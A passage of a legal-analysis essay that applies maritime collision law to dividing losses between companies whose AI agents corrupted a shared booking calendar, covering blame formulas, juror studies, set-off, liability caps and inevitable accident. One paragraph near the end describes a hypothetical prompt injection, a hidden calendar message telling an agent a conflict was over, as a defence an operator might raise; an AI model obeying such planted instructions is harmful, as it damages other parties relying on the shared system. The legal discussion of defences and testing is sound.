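Researchers have proposed formulas that leave less to a judge's discretion. One is the Shapley value, which assigned 49 of the 90 corrupted runs in the replays to Agent A and 41 to Agent B, or 54% and 46%. This split differs from 70/30 because the formula leaves out Agent A's duty to yield, which weighs heavily with a judge.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, examined several formulas for agents working together on a task. They measured the harm as the gap between what the agents achieved and the best they could have achieved together. These are four of the properties they considered desirable:

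- **Efficiency:** the agents' shares add up to the whole harm.
- **Symmetry:** agents that contribute equally receive equal blame.
- **Invariance:** an agent that contributes nothing receives no blame.
- **Performance monotonicity:** an agent never receives more blame for switching to behaviour that improves the result, as long as the other agents behave as before.

The paper proves that no formula can have all four. The Shapley value has the first three but can punish an improvement.

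To see how, suppose Agent B has a new habit of moving its own request as soon as it detects a conflict. This helps against an agent that never yields, so corruptions fall from 90 runs in 100 to 70. But if Agent A does yield, both agents may move to the same new slot and clash again, so corruptions in that situation rise from 2 runs to 40. The other replay figures stay the same. Agent B's blame is the average of what its conduct adds in each situation:

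$$\text{before: } \frac{(90-10)+(2-0)}{2}=41, \qquad \text{after: } \frac{(70-10)+(40-0)}{2}=50.$$

Agent B's blame rises, and its share of the total goes from 46% to 71%, even though it has made the actual encounter safer. The increase reflects a real weakness in the new habit, which could be dangerous in other encounters. That is useful to a developer, but a judge dividing the loss from this encounter should not make the haulier pay more because its agent made that encounter safer.

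The same effect appeared in the paper's simulation, where two agents steered one figure around a grid and one could override the other by taking a penalty. Under the Shapley value, the agent that could override did not receive its lowest blame when its expectations of the other's behavior were accurate.

Other formulas have different weaknesses. Applied to the original replays, they give these results:

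| Formula | Agent A | Agent B | Total, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution: the harm each agent could have prevented alone | 88 | 80 | 168 |
| Shapley value | 49 | 41 | 90 |
| Average participation, the paper's own method | 44.3 | 41.7 | 86 |
| Max-efficient rationality: no agent or group gets more blame than the harm it could have prevented | 10 to 88 | 80 to 2 | 90 |

Marginal contribution never increases an agent's blame for performing better, but here it assigns almost twice as much blame as there is harm. Average participation never assigns more blame than there is harm, and it satisfies a weaker version of performance monotonicity, but it leaves some harm unassigned. Max-efficient rationality allows almost any division of the dock-slot loss, so the adjudicator would need another rule to choose one.

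Triantafyllou and colleagues also proposed that uncertainty in the evidence about the agents' behaviour shouldn't increase the blame an agent receives. They named this property Blackstone consistency, after the English jurist who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. One way to achieve it is to give each agent the lowest blame that the evidence allows. If we apply the sampling ranges from the replays and treat the original 90 bad runs as fixed, Agent A is blamed for about 44.5 of them and Agent B for about 36.8, which leaves almost 9 assigned to neither agent.

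Leaving some blame unassigned is a sensible precaution when blame leads to punishment, but it works less well for dividing a loss, because whoever suffered the loss would bear the unassigned part by default. A formula is better used as a check. An adjudicator who moves from 54/46 to 70/30 should be able to explain the 16-point difference, and Agent A's duty to yield is a good explanation.

### What people do when they blame the AI

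In American courts, juries often set the percentages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how jurors might treat an AI system. Each of 199 American participants read about two of four invented accidents involving generative AI, such as one in which a system deleted business data. They divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

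Of the 190 participants who passed the reading checks for both accidents, 69, or 36%, had blamed the AI itself at least once. Three participants made the same first division in one scenario but changed it in different ways:

| Division of fault | Victim | Deploying company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant's revision | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
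| Another's revision | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The third's revision | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The deploying company took on the AI's whole share in only one of these revisions. Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) moved some of its share to the victim, the user or both. Part of that shift is arithmetic, because removing one party and scaling up the rest raises each remaining party's percentage. After allowing for this, the researchers still found a shift to the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

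Maritime law largely avoids this problem. Lawyers speak of a ship's fault, but the ship's owners or other people responsible for it have to pay. Similarly, an adjudicator should set one percentage for each agent's side and never a separate percentage for the agent itself. Otherwise a finding that Agent A was "15% to blame" could increase the haulier's share even though the haulier has no control over Agent A.

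The experiment also suggests that people are better at ranking faults than at putting numbers on them. When participants' answers about causation and the duty and ability to prevent harm ranked one party above another, participants gave the higher-ranked party at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. When their answers ranked two parties equally, they gave those parties shares within ten percentage points of each other in only 37% of comparisons. It therefore makes sense for an adjudicator to decide first which side was more to blame, then roughly how many times more, and only then choose a percentage.

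The researchers also wanted to know whether jurors change their percentages once they learn how these affect the payments. In some American states, victims get no compensation if their share of the fault reaches a threshold, often 50% or 51%. In others, one careless defendant may have to pay the other defendants' shares as well.

After learning about a rule of this kind, participants moved across its threshold in 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that had learned only about rules without thresholds. One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, which restored the victim's compensation, while giving the same reasons as before. The average effect was a small shift of 3.9 percentage points in the victim's favour. All four accidents involved a human victim and one AI system, so people might react differently to two companies whose agents had damaged each other.

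### Working out who pays whom

Once the percentages are fixed, each operator recovers the share of its loss that matches the other side's fault. If the retailer's agent is 70% at fault and the haulier's 30%, the retailer recovers 30% of its $900,000 loss, or $270,000, and the haulier recovers 70% of its $300,000 loss, or $210,000. If they set one claim off against the other, the haulier pays the retailer $60,000, even though the retailer's agent was more at fault. The retailer still bears $840,000 of the combined $1.2 million loss.

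| Fault, retailer/haulier | Retailer recovers | Haulier recovers | Net payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | $450,000 | $150,000 | Haulier pays $300,000 |
| 54/46 (Shapley value) | $410,000 | $163,000 | Haulier pays $247,000 |
| 70/30 | $270,000 | $210,000 | Haulier pays $60,000 |
| 75/25 | $225,000 | $225,000 | None |
| 80/20 | $180,000 | $240,000 | Retailer pays $60,000 |

Each percentage point is worth $12,000. If the retailer is 75% at fault, neither company pays the other, because the retailer suffered 75% of the two operators' loss. If its share of the fault is higher, the retailer pays. Two reasonable adjudicators could therefore agree about everything that happened and still disagree about which company should pay.

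A different legal rule can change the payments even more. The dock-slot case involves no ships, so a US court might apply a state's ordinary negligence law. If that state bars claimants who are at least half to blame, the retailer, at 70% fault, recovers nothing, but the haulier still recovers its $210,000. Under the older doctrine of contributory negligence, any fault bars a claim, so neither side recovers anything. The platform could reduce this uncertainty by writing proportionate fault into its terms of use, as far as the governing law allows.

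Set-off also protects a company if the other one goes bankrupt. If the haulier did, the retailer would pay nothing and have an unpaid claim for $60,000. Without set-off, it might have to pay $210,000 to the haulier's creditors and get back only a fraction of its own $270,000. Courts already worked this way under equal division. In *The North Star* (1882), which Stewart quotes, the Supreme Court put all the damage into "one common mass", divided it equally and ordered a single payment to even out the burden.

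### When liability has a cap

Shipowners can usually cap what they pay for an accident, and the 1911 Act preserves that right even when they are at fault. The cap is hard to break. In March 2025 the container ship Solong hit the tanker Stena Immaculate off eastern England, killing a seafarer and starting a massive fire. In May 2026 a London judge ruled that Solong's owners could limit their liability, and gCaptain's *UK Court Upholds Virtually Unbreakable Liability Shield in Solong Stena Immaculate Collision* says the decision reinforced such protections.

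No general law gives the operators of AI agents a similar cap, but a contract might. Suppose the calendar's terms of use limit each operator's liability to $40,000. The result then depends on the order of the calculation:

- **Set off first:** the haulier's net debt is $60,000, which the cap reduces to $40,000. The haulier pays $40,000.
- **Cap first:** the retailer's $270,000 claim and the haulier's $210,000 claim both shrink to $40,000. They cancel out, and nobody pays anything.

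For ships, the 1976 Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims, which applied in the Solong case, sets off the claims first and applies the cap only to the balance. A platform should follow the same order and state it in its terms. Capping first erases the difference between two claims just because both are large, and here it would cost the retailer $40,000.

### The customer who did nothing wrong

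The customer has no share of the fault, so its $200,000 loss needs separate treatment. Under several liability, the 1910 Convention's rule for property damage, each company pays only its own share. By analogy, the retailer would pay $140,000 and the haulier $60,000. Under joint liability, the customer could claim the full $200,000 from either company, and that company could then recover the other's share from the other. If both companies can pay, each ends up paying the same amount under either rule.

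| Who can pay | Several liability | Joint liability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | The customer collects $140,000 from the retailer and $60,000 from the haulier | The customer collects $200,000 from either, and the companies then settle up 70/30 |
| Only the haulier | The customer collects $60,000 and loses $140,000 | The haulier bears all $200,000 |
| Only the retailer | The customer collects $140,000 and loses $60,000 | The retailer bears all $200,000 |

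The United States never accepted several liability for cargo damage. Rares, a former Australian federal judge, argues in *The Collision Convention 1910* that other countries should abandon it because it prevents owners of cargo and other property on board one ship from recovering that ship's share of their loss from the other ship.

The restriction matters most when a contract protects the carrying ship, and the 1911 Act leaves such contracts in force. By analogy, suppose the customer's contract excludes the retailer's liability for missed deliveries. Under several liability, the customer recovers only the haulier's $60,000 share, whereas joint liability would let the customer collect all $200,000 from the haulier.

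The haulier might not then be able to recover $140,000 from the retailer. Shipowners are already jointly liable for death and injury, but under the 1911 Act one owner can't recover from another what the victim couldn't have claimed from that owner directly. If the same restriction applied here, the haulier would pay the entire $200,000 despite being only 30% at fault. That seems unfair, because the customer agreed to the exclusion and the haulier had no say in it. Joint liability is easier to defend when the retailer is bankrupt, since someone has to bear its share and the customer did nothing wrong.

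Nguyen and colleagues propose joint liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. In their experiment, blame often moved from the AI to its user, who may have too little money to compensate the victim. They admit that their proposal could slow innovation at smaller companies and doesn't help when the blame moves to the victim.

A cap would reduce what the customer recovers under either rule. In maritime law, one cap normally covers all the property claims from an accident together. The defendants in *MS "Solong" Schiffahrtsgesellschaft mbH & Co KG v Samskip Multimodal BV* (Baker, 2026) are therefore a container logistics company and everyone else with a claim from the Solong collision. If the $40,000 cap worked this way, the haulier would owe the retailer and the customer $60,000 each but pay them $20,000 each. The retailer would pay the customer $40,000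 of the $140,000 it owed. Under several liability, the customer would therefore recover $60,000 of its $200,000 loss.

A bankrupt party's share can also fall on the others who were at fault. Nguyen and colleagues explain that American law usually divides it in proportion to the others' shares. In one case, a court rejected an equal split and raised the remaining shares from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. Suppose the calendar's provider had also been 20% at fault and had gone bankrupt, leaving the retailer with 56% and the haulier with 24%. Dividing the missing share in proportion would raise the retailer to 70% and the haulier to 30%. An equal split would raise them to 66% and 34%, which on a total loss of $1.4 million would cost the haulier $56,000 more than the proportional split.

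## Deciding cases where no fault can be shown

Percentages are useful only once somebody has proved fault on both sides, and in some disputes nobody can. Three variations on the dock-slot case show why percentages may not help. If Agent A had yielded within seconds, Agent B had never resubmitted and the calendar had still broken down, neither side would be at fault. If the platform had lost its records, nobody might know whether the agents or a failing disk had corrupted the calendar. And if the records showed that both agents broke the rules, but not how badly, both sides would be at fault to unknown degrees.

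The 1910 Convention, applied by analogy, gives these results:

| Finding | Rule | Retailer bears | Haulier bears | Customer bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side at fault | Article 2 | $900,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Cause remains in doubt | Article 2 | $900,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Both at fault, degrees unknown | Article 4 | $700,000 | $700,000 | $0 |

Moving from Article 2 to Article 4 transfers $300,000 from the haulier to the retailer. The two operators then bear the customer's $200,000 equally.

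In other cases, somebody was clearly careless but the court can't tell who. American judges called this inscrutable fault and disagreed about it for decades. A federal judge in Maine thought in *The Nautilus* (1854) that the ships should split the loss, and a federal court in New York took the same view in *The Comet* (1870). Yet the US Supreme Court had already held in 1868 that if there is reasonable doubt about who is to blame, the loss stays with whoever suffered it. The Second Circuit reached the same result in *The Jumna* (1906) and found that it didn't matter whether the case was one of inscrutable fault or inevitable accident.

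The Convention has no separate rule for inscrutable fault. Article 2, which covers a cause "left in doubt", fits it better than Article 4, which begins "If two or more vessels are in fault" (Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide text).

### The test for inevitable accident

The US Supreme Court's 1868 ruling in *The Grace Girdler* concerned a collision between a yacht and a schooner on New York's East River. Both were tacking down the river when a steam ferry crossed the yacht's path. The yacht turned sharply to avoid the ferry and ended up in front of the schooner, which had just tacked and was moving too slowly to steer. The schooner's jib-boom went through the yacht's mainsail and tipped the yacht over until it filled and sank.

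The majority found neither vessel at fault, so the yacht's owners bore the loss. It defined an inevitable accident as one that happens even though a ship is going about lawful business in a lawful way and taking proper precautions. The precautions must be reasonable, of a kind that long experience has found sufficient, but "the highest degree of caution that can be used is not required". The word "inevitable" is therefore misleading, since extraordinary care might have prevented the accident. The majority admitted some doubt, and three judges dissented because they couldn't see how a collision in daylight, on smooth water and in fair weather could be inevitable.

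A party that blames a machine has more to prove. In *The Merchant Prince (No 2)* (1892), a Court of Appeal case, a steamship's steering failed on the River Mersey and it ran into a ship at anchor. Hitting an anchored ship in daylight is strong evidence of carelessness, so the steamship's owners had to explain the collision. Lord Justice Fry said they could either show what caused it and that ordinary care could not have avoided the result, or list every possible cause and show that ordinary care could not have avoided the result of any of them.

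The owners failed because they knew their new steering chain would stretch and could then jam, and they could have kept the hand steering ready on such a crowded river.

In two American cases about broken steering cables, the outcome depended heavily on the list of possible causes. In the Second Circuit's *The Edmund Moran* (1910), a tug's cable snapped and the tug cut the stern off a coal boat. The cable came from a first-class manufacturer, and the crew inspected it twice a week. But the defence failed because the owner couldn't explain the break, and one possible cause was that the pilot had come so close to the coal boat that he had to turn violently.

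The defense of inevitable accident succeeded in the Sixth Circuit's *The Olympia* (1894), where a steamer on the Detroit River lost its steering when a steering rope broke, and hit a schooner under tow. The court considered visible defects in the rope, rough handling of the steering engine, a sudden strain from steam or a submerged log, and a hidden flaw. The rope was less than two seasons old, and such ropes lasted at least three years. According to the captain, the mate had inspected it a few hours earlier, and nobody had turned the wheel suddenly. The court did not settle on one cause, but it was satisfied that ordinary care would not have prevented any of them.

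Read literally, Fry's test is harsher than the usual civil standard. Suppose Agent A ignored the conflict, and an expert assigns a 60% chance to an undetectable fault in the calendar's notices, 25% to a hidden flaw in the model and 15% to a timeout that the retailer had set wrongly. The retailer is then 85% likely to be blameless, but it fails the test because one possible cause was avoidable. This strictness is defensible when the retailer holds most of the evidence about its own agent. The court in *The Olympia* also kept the test reasonable by considering only causes that the evidence or the lawyers had suggested.

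The burden arises only after the other side has shown conduct that suggests carelessness, such as running into an anchored ship. It is probably compatible with Article 6, which still allows inferences from the facts. In the dock-slot case, Agent A's failure to yield would be enough to require an explanation from the retailer.

### Four excuses an AI operator might offer

No court has applied this test to AI agents, so the requirements below are transfers by analogy.

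| Excuse | Testing beforehand | Monitoring | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen output | Many simulated conflicts, each repeated several times | A check for an agent that keeps writing during a conflict | A fixed rule outside the model that blocks further writes |
| Undiscovered software defect | Tests of the whole agent after every update | A record of earlier errors, including those that cleared themselves | A tested way to stop the agent or restore an older version |
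| Outage at a supplier | A rehearsal with the supplier's service switched off | An alert when replies slow down or stop | Stop writing and call a person |
| Manipulated input | Trials with hostile messages and calendar entries | Logs of the raw input, and alerts when a message contradicts the calendar | Confirmation from the calendar before acting on another party's message |

The Fifth Circuit's *Atkins v. Lorentzen* (1964) is the closest maritime parallel to an AI agent's unforeseen output. The Martha Anne, a small banana carrier, was about to pass a freighter safely in the ship channel at Mobile, Alabama, when it swerved into the freighter's path from 300 feet away. They collided less than ten seconds later. The steering had worked before the accident, and it worked on the way back to port and passed an inspection there.

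This evidence counted against the owner whether or not the steering had a hidden defect. If it did, he had offered no evidence of maintenance from which the court could infer proper care. If it did not, the most likely explanation was bad steering by the crew. The court added that an inspection in port showed only that the mechanism was working then, not that it could never malfunction.

The retailer would have the same problem if it reran Agent A a thousand times after the accident and the agent yielded every time. The reruns wouldn't explain why the agent behaved badly in the encounter, and might show only that the failure was rare.

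Rare failures are predictable in bulk. Suppose Agent A fails to yield in one conflict out of 1,000 and meets 50 conflicts a day. The chance of at least one failure in a 30-day month is

$$1 - 0.999^{1500} \approx 78\%.$$

The retailer could have predicted that a conflict would soon go wrong, though not which one. A short test wouldn't reveal the problem, because after 300 clean trials the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials.

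A fallback is therefore better evidence of care than a long test record. If the fallback is a fixed rule that catches 99 out of every 100 failures to yield, and it fails independently of the agent, only one conflict in 100,000 goes wrong, or about one every five and a half years at 50 conflicts a day. An operator with such a fallback can plausibly claim inevitable accident when the agent and the fallback fail together.

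English law seems to be moving towards a similar distinction between an unpredictable act and an unpredictable kind of act. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on English law, published a non-binding statement on liability for AI harms. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes its conclusion that a developer or deployer is highly likely to be liable for an AI's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Ignoring a booking conflict is a very foreseeable kind of act, even if the agent's reasons for it are odd. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* also allows evidence about foreseeability, although it bars the defence that the AI acted autonomously.

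An undiscovered software defect resembles the Olympia's rope more closely. The court accepted that a shipowner does not guarantee to strangers that its equipment is sound, so buying suitable equipment from a reputable supplier and inspecting it can be enough. But that owner could check the rope only by hand and eye, because finding a hidden flaw would have meant taking it apart. Engineers can test software thousands of times without damaging it, so an operator will find it harder to show that a defect could not reasonably have been found, particularly if the supplier had published a warning about it.

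An owner who denies fault also has to explain any earlier trouble with the same equipment. The Olympia's rope had broken the year before, which would have counted heavily against the owner if the evidence hadn't traced that break to a warped pulley block. The owner in the Exchequer Court of Canada's *The Poplar Bay Steamship Co. v. The Ship Charles Dick* (1925) had no such explanation. The Charles Dick hit another ship in the Welland Canal after a small gear in its steering supposedly jammed for the first time. That jam could have marked only three of the gear's 18 teeth, but the judge found similar grooves on 12 or 13 more. He thought the gear had probably jammed before and that somebody had freed it without calling the engineer. An agent's error log can provide similar evidence if it shows that the same error cleared after a retry dozens of times before the accident.

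The Charles Dick is also the best guide to outages. The judge held that even if the jam was unexpected and nobody's fault, the collision was not an inevitable accident. The captain should have tested the steering before pulling away from the bank. The ship had a second working wheel and an anchor, but the mate was on the upper bridge, not near either of them. The judge wrote that "it is no answer that the unexpected happened" if poor planning had left the ship unprepared.

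CMI's sub-group on autonomous ships discussed a more lenient approach. One participant asked why the shipowner should be at fault if a satellite link is badly delayed or breaks down. Such failures may account for a large share of collisions involving autonomous ships. The outage may well not be the fault of anyone on board, but the owner still decides what the ship does when it loses the link. In the dock-slot case, the haulier's model provider might have gone down at 14:02, leaving a simple retry program to resubmit Agent B's request until 14:06. The haulier could blame the provider for the outage but not for the resubmissions, which came from the haulier's own system.

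The Sixth Circuit noticed that kind of delay in a 1916 case about a ship called the Bethlehem. The court pointed out that at least three minutes passed between the discovery of the steering failure and the collision, more than enough to switch to emergency steering if the ship had carried any. Nobody had argued the point, so the court rejected the defence on other grounds.

The excuse most likely to work is that someone manipulated the agent's input, because then somebody else did wrong. For example, a stranger might have hidden a message in a calendar entry telling Agent A that the conflict was over. The UK taskforce compares misuse of AI with a knife attack. The knife's manufacturer generally isn't liable, because the criminal made an independent decision. The taskforce makes exceptions for AI that was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, and for misuse that the developer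 or deployer could and should have prevented.

Those exceptions could easily cover Agent A. Hidden instructions are a well-known way of attacking language models, and the agent could have checked with the calendar directly. The Olympia's owner had no such precaution available against a submerged log, and so would not have been at fault for hitting one. A novel attack that got past a working check would be a much better excuse. If the message came from the haulier's own agent, the retailer could prove fault on the other side and wouldn't need to plead inevitable accident.

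### Who pays for an unidentified programming error?

Sometimes everyone accepts that software went wrong, but no expert can find the error. CMI's sub-group considered whether the ships would then share liability equally under Article 4. The general view was that the rule for faults of unknown degree should apply to autonomous ships as it does to others. But in discussing faults that might fall outside the Convention, participants suggested that if neither ship was at fault, the two should share liability equally under Article 4, or each should bear its own losses under Article 2 if the cause was unknown.

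The suggestion that two faultless ships should share losses equally is hard to reconcile with Article 4 of the Convention, which requires fault on both sides. It could also produce perverse results. Suppose an unidentified error in the retailer's Agent A corrupted the calendar while the haulier's Agent B worked perfectly. Equal division would make the haulier pay the retailer $300,000 because the retailer lost more, even though the retailer's own software had failed.

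The marine insurers' association, IUMI, discussed the related problem of a collision caused by the fault of a software or internet contractor. The Convention assumes that either the shipowners or their servants are at fault, or the cause lies outside the ships. A contractor's error fits neither description, because the cause lies within one ship although nobody working for the owner did wrong. IUMI thought a court might apply Article 4 or Article 2 by analogy, or decide that the Convention doesn't apply and use other national rules. It warned that the choice could make a substantial difference.

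In the dock-slot case, the haulier would bear $300,000 under Article 2, $700,000 under Article 4, and nothing if the court treated Agent A's error as the only fault. National law could produce any of these results or a different one.

An adjudicator should therefore decide whether each side was at fault before considering how to divide the loss. They can find that an agent ignored a clear rule without knowing which line of code failed. Equal division is appropriate when both agents ignored clear rules and the evidence doesn't show which was worse. The adjudicator shouldn't use it to avoid deciding whether the haulier did anything wrong.

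### Will opaque software make "no fault" common?

Carey doubts that anyone could establish why a self-learning ship acted as it did. Participants in CMI's sub-group asked whether autonomous ships would make it more likely that nobody could establish fault and nobody would have to pay. But the UK taskforce, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), considers the problems of proof "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other fields.

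Opacity is a handicap for an operator that pleads inevitable accident. Lord Esher asked in *The Merchant Prince* how an owner who couldn't name the cause could claim that its result was unavoidable, and an operator that can't explain its agent will face the same question. Opacity is a danger when the claimant can't show anything suspicious, because the case then never reaches that plea and the cause remains in doubt under Article 2.

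Courts can still infer fault from strange behaviour, as the court did in *Atkins*. This works well when an agent resubmits a request 500 times, but poorly when it makes an ordinary misjudgement, such as waiting 40 seconds when 30 would have been safe.

Another reply is to draw inferences against an operator whose logs are missing. The idea is very old. Under the medieval Laws of Wisby, which Carey quotes, a ship that ran into another shared the damage if its master and crew swore that they couldn't help it. If they refused to swear, their ship paid for everything. The judge in the Charles Dick case likewise pointed out that the engineer's log was missing and that the master, mate and helmsman had not testified about earlier jams.

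But lost evidence doesn't always mean guilt. The broken ends of the Olympia's rope disappeared before trial, after the mate who was supposed to keep them had died. The court excused the loss because many witnesses had seen the ends and described them the same way. An operator that loses one log but can produce matching records from the calendar deserves similar treatment.

Neither reply helps when the logs are complete but still don't show why an agent acted as it did. For that situation, CMI's sub-group relied on the Convention's wording, which refers to the fault of a vessel, not of a master, crew member or other person. The sub-group thought a court could therefore find a ship at fault without identifying a careless human. IUMI reads the Convention more narrowly and expects courts to look instead for poor management of the ship. The poor management may have happened long before the collision,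 and the standards for judging it are vaguer, so courts would have more freedom to find fault or reject it.

The sub-group's reading suits AI agents better because it relies on conduct that logs can show. But if every bad outcome counted as the vessel's fault, the rule would become strict liability, so the adjudicator still has to apply a standard of reasonable care.

Outside shipping, this reading may not be available. The UK taskforce holds that an AI has no legal personality, so an operator can't be vicariously liable for it as an employer is for an employee. A claimant in negligence has to show that a person or company was careless. A platform could avoid the problem by stating in its terms that each operator is responsible for its agent's breaches of the platform's rules, even if no one can explain them.

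Better evidence can make these cases rarer. The court in *The Worthington Davis* observed that inscrutable fault had become uncommon since ships began to carry coloured lights and sound fog signals, because it was easier to establish what each ship had done. A shared calendar that records every request and withdrawal can likewise help establish what each software agent did, even if nobody learns why.

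## Dividing an agent's share among developer, operator and user

A 70/30 split leaves the retailer bearing $980,000 of the $1.4 million lost in the dock-slot case: $630,000 of its own loss, $210,000 of the haulier's and $140,000 of the customer's. Yet the retailer may have done little wrong. The developer of Agent A may have sold a model it knew was faulty, or the user, the person who gave the agent its instructions, may have told it never to give up a slot.

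Maritime law handles this in two stages. The court first fixes the fault of each ship as a unit, without separating the master's mistakes from the pilot's, and the owner pays. The owner can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. By analogy, the haulier shouldn't have to find out who trained Agent A's model before claiming. The retailer chose the agent and has contracts with its suppliers, so it is better placed to pursue them.

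### The ship pays first

The hardest case for this method is a ship's pilot required by law. On 15 July 1863 the steamship China was leaving New York for Liverpool under a licensed pilot, as state law required, when it hit and sank the brig Kentucky. Everyone agreed that the pilot alone was to blame. The China's owners argued that it was unjust to make them pay when a statute had compelled them to take the pilot.

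In *The China* (1868), the U.S. Supreme Court held the ship liable even though its pilot was at fault. The Court reasoned that a pilot works for the ship's benefit, that the owner pays him, and that the master can remove him if he is drunk or plainly incapable. Also, a victim who could sue only the pilot would often get nothing, particularly when the damage was large. The owner kept the same remedies against the pilot as against anyone else on board who had done wrong.

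The court could reach this result because American admiralty law lets a victim sue the ship itself. A collision creates a maritime lien, a claim on the ship at fault that follows it even to a new owner.

English courts took the opposite view for much of the nineteenth century and excused the owner if a compulsory pilot alone was at fault. Article 5 of the 1910 Convention rejected that defence. Lyne had objected in *Memorandum by Sir W. Lyne on the Brussels Draft Conventions* (1907) that an owner shouldn't answer for a pilot required by law unless the master could have prevented the accident. The text in the Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide includes an additional article that let countries postpone Article 5 until they had agreed on limits to shipowners' liability.

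The American rule didn't cover damage on land. In December 1892 the French steamship La Bretagne, also under a compulsory pilot, hit a New York pier and caused more than $13,000 of damage. The pier's owner therefore had to sue the shipping company at common law instead of suing the ship in admiralty. In *Homer Ramsdell Transportation Company v. La Compagnie Générale Transatlantique* (1901), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the company wasn't liable for a pilot it had been forced to take. If the same pilot had hit another ship, that ship's owner could have recovered the damage from La Bretagne.

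AI agents fall into this gap because nobody can sue or seize one. A court applying ordinary negligence law has no ready-made way to hold the retailer liable for a fault that lies wholly with the developer. The platform terms suggested earlier, which make each operator liable for its agent, would fill the gap. They could also require a deposit or insurance, to give victims the kind of security that a ship's value provides after a collision.

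Both stages can take place in one lawsuit. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *The Barnstable* (1901), a ship was liable for the negligence of the charterers, who had hired it and were navigating it. The court allowed the owners to bring the charterers into the same case, so that it could decide whether the charterers should bear the damages. A tribunal could bring in Agent A's developer in the same way.

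### Is the model a pilot, a crew member or a part?

A shipowner isn't liable for everyone who contributed to the ship. Comité Maritime International's *Measures to Address Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* (2024) explains that the owner would normally be liable for a remote operator, much as for a master on board, but normally not for shipyards, equipment makers or software developers. The further someone's work is from running the ship, and the less the owner controls it, the harder it is to hold the owner liable for that person's mistakes.

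On this approach, a model bought from another company seems to count as a part. The retailer would be at fault only if it had chosen, tested or maintained the model carelessly. The haulier would have to pursue the developer for anything else, which would mean finding the error, linking it to the loss and perhaps overcoming a time limit, since the developer may have made the mistake years earlier.

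But a part doesn't usually decide where the ship goes. Comité Maritime International observes that it would be a major change to maritime law if owners could escape liability for the control and manoeuvring of their ships by contracting them out. A model that decides whether to yield is doing that kind of work, so it is more like a pilot than a part. A pilot is an outside expert who handles the ship without belonging to the crew.

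The retailer chose its model freely, which makes the case for holding the operator liable stronger than it was in *The China*. But the case is weaker in another respect, because a pilot could rarely pay for a sunken ship, whereas a large AI developer may have far more money than the retailer. The reason for charging the operator first is therefore that a case against the developer is difficult to prove.

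The comparison with a crew member works best for an agent that has an ongoing job and takes daily instructions. It fails for training and discipline, because the retailer can't retrain the underlying model and thousands of other companies may be using the same one.

The pilot is the best comparison for the first stage because it keeps the haulier out of the argument between the retailer and its supplier. Treating the model as a part is more useful in the second stage, when the adjudicator has to examine the developer's design, testing and warnings. Both apply existing rules by analogy, and the first goes further than most shipping law would for a software supplier.

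### Competing theories of liability

Legal scholars have reached similar conclusions with different arguments. Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, proposes a rule like the one that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs. Whoever deploys a machine would be liable for wrongful harm it causes while deployed, even if no human was careless. The machine would count as a legal agent but not a legal person. Without such a rule, Huberman argues, innocent victims would bear the losses from behaviour that nobody can trace to a human mistake.

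This fits the first stage well, but a court would have to accept a new legal category. The UK taskforce's view that an operator can't be vicariously liable for an AI shows how far English law is from accepting one.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin avoid that difficulty by describing AI systems as risky agents without intentions. Since there is no state of mind to examine, they argue that the law should apply objective standards of conduct to the people and companies that use these systems. *Governing AI Agents* cites their argument that replacing a human agent with an AI one shouldn't reduce a person's duty of care. That matches the minimum standard drawn earlier from the MASS Code, but the adjudicator still needs a rule to divide the loss between the retailer and the developer.

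Agency law, which governs people who act for others, offers one way to divide an agent's share of fault. Under it, a person's liability for another's wrongs depends partly on how much control that person has over the other. In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt warns that applying this rule naively to AI would reward operators for failing to control their agents. For example, a retailer that let its AI agent act freely would be safer from claims than one that supervised its agent.

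Kolt would instead look at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. Evidence about prevention includes who had the safety test results and who could change the agent's design. The ability to prevent harm is a good guide to dividing the retailer's $980,000, but resources are a less suitable one. Considering resources makes sense when a victim might otherwise go unpaid, but between two solvent companies it would make the richer one pay more for the same mistake.

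Kolt also points to a rule that makes a person liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent. That rule would cover a retailer that put Agent A on the calendar without checking whether the agent could yield.

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes five levels of autonomy. Users would bear most of the liability at levels 1 and 2. Liability would begin to shift to developers at levels 3 and 4, and developers would bear more of it at level 5. The think tank borrows the idea from British law on self-driving vehicles. Under that law, an insurer pays the victim promptly and can then recover the money from the company best placed to prevent the harm, a procedure that closely resembles the maritime one.

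The levels themselves are a weaker guide, because operators often choose how much autonomy to allow. If the retailer had switched off a setting that required human approval, Agent A would have become more autonomous by the retailer's choice, and that shouldn't move the loss to the developer.

### Reading the log and drawing the graph

The interaction-based framework in *Acting with AI* offers a more detailed way to examine such decisions. A court would classify the harmful step by answering four questions from the log:

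- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of recorded steps connect that goal to the harmful act?
- Was the act within the agent's permissions?
- Did the agent do something high-risk, such as making a large payment, without asking for confirmation?

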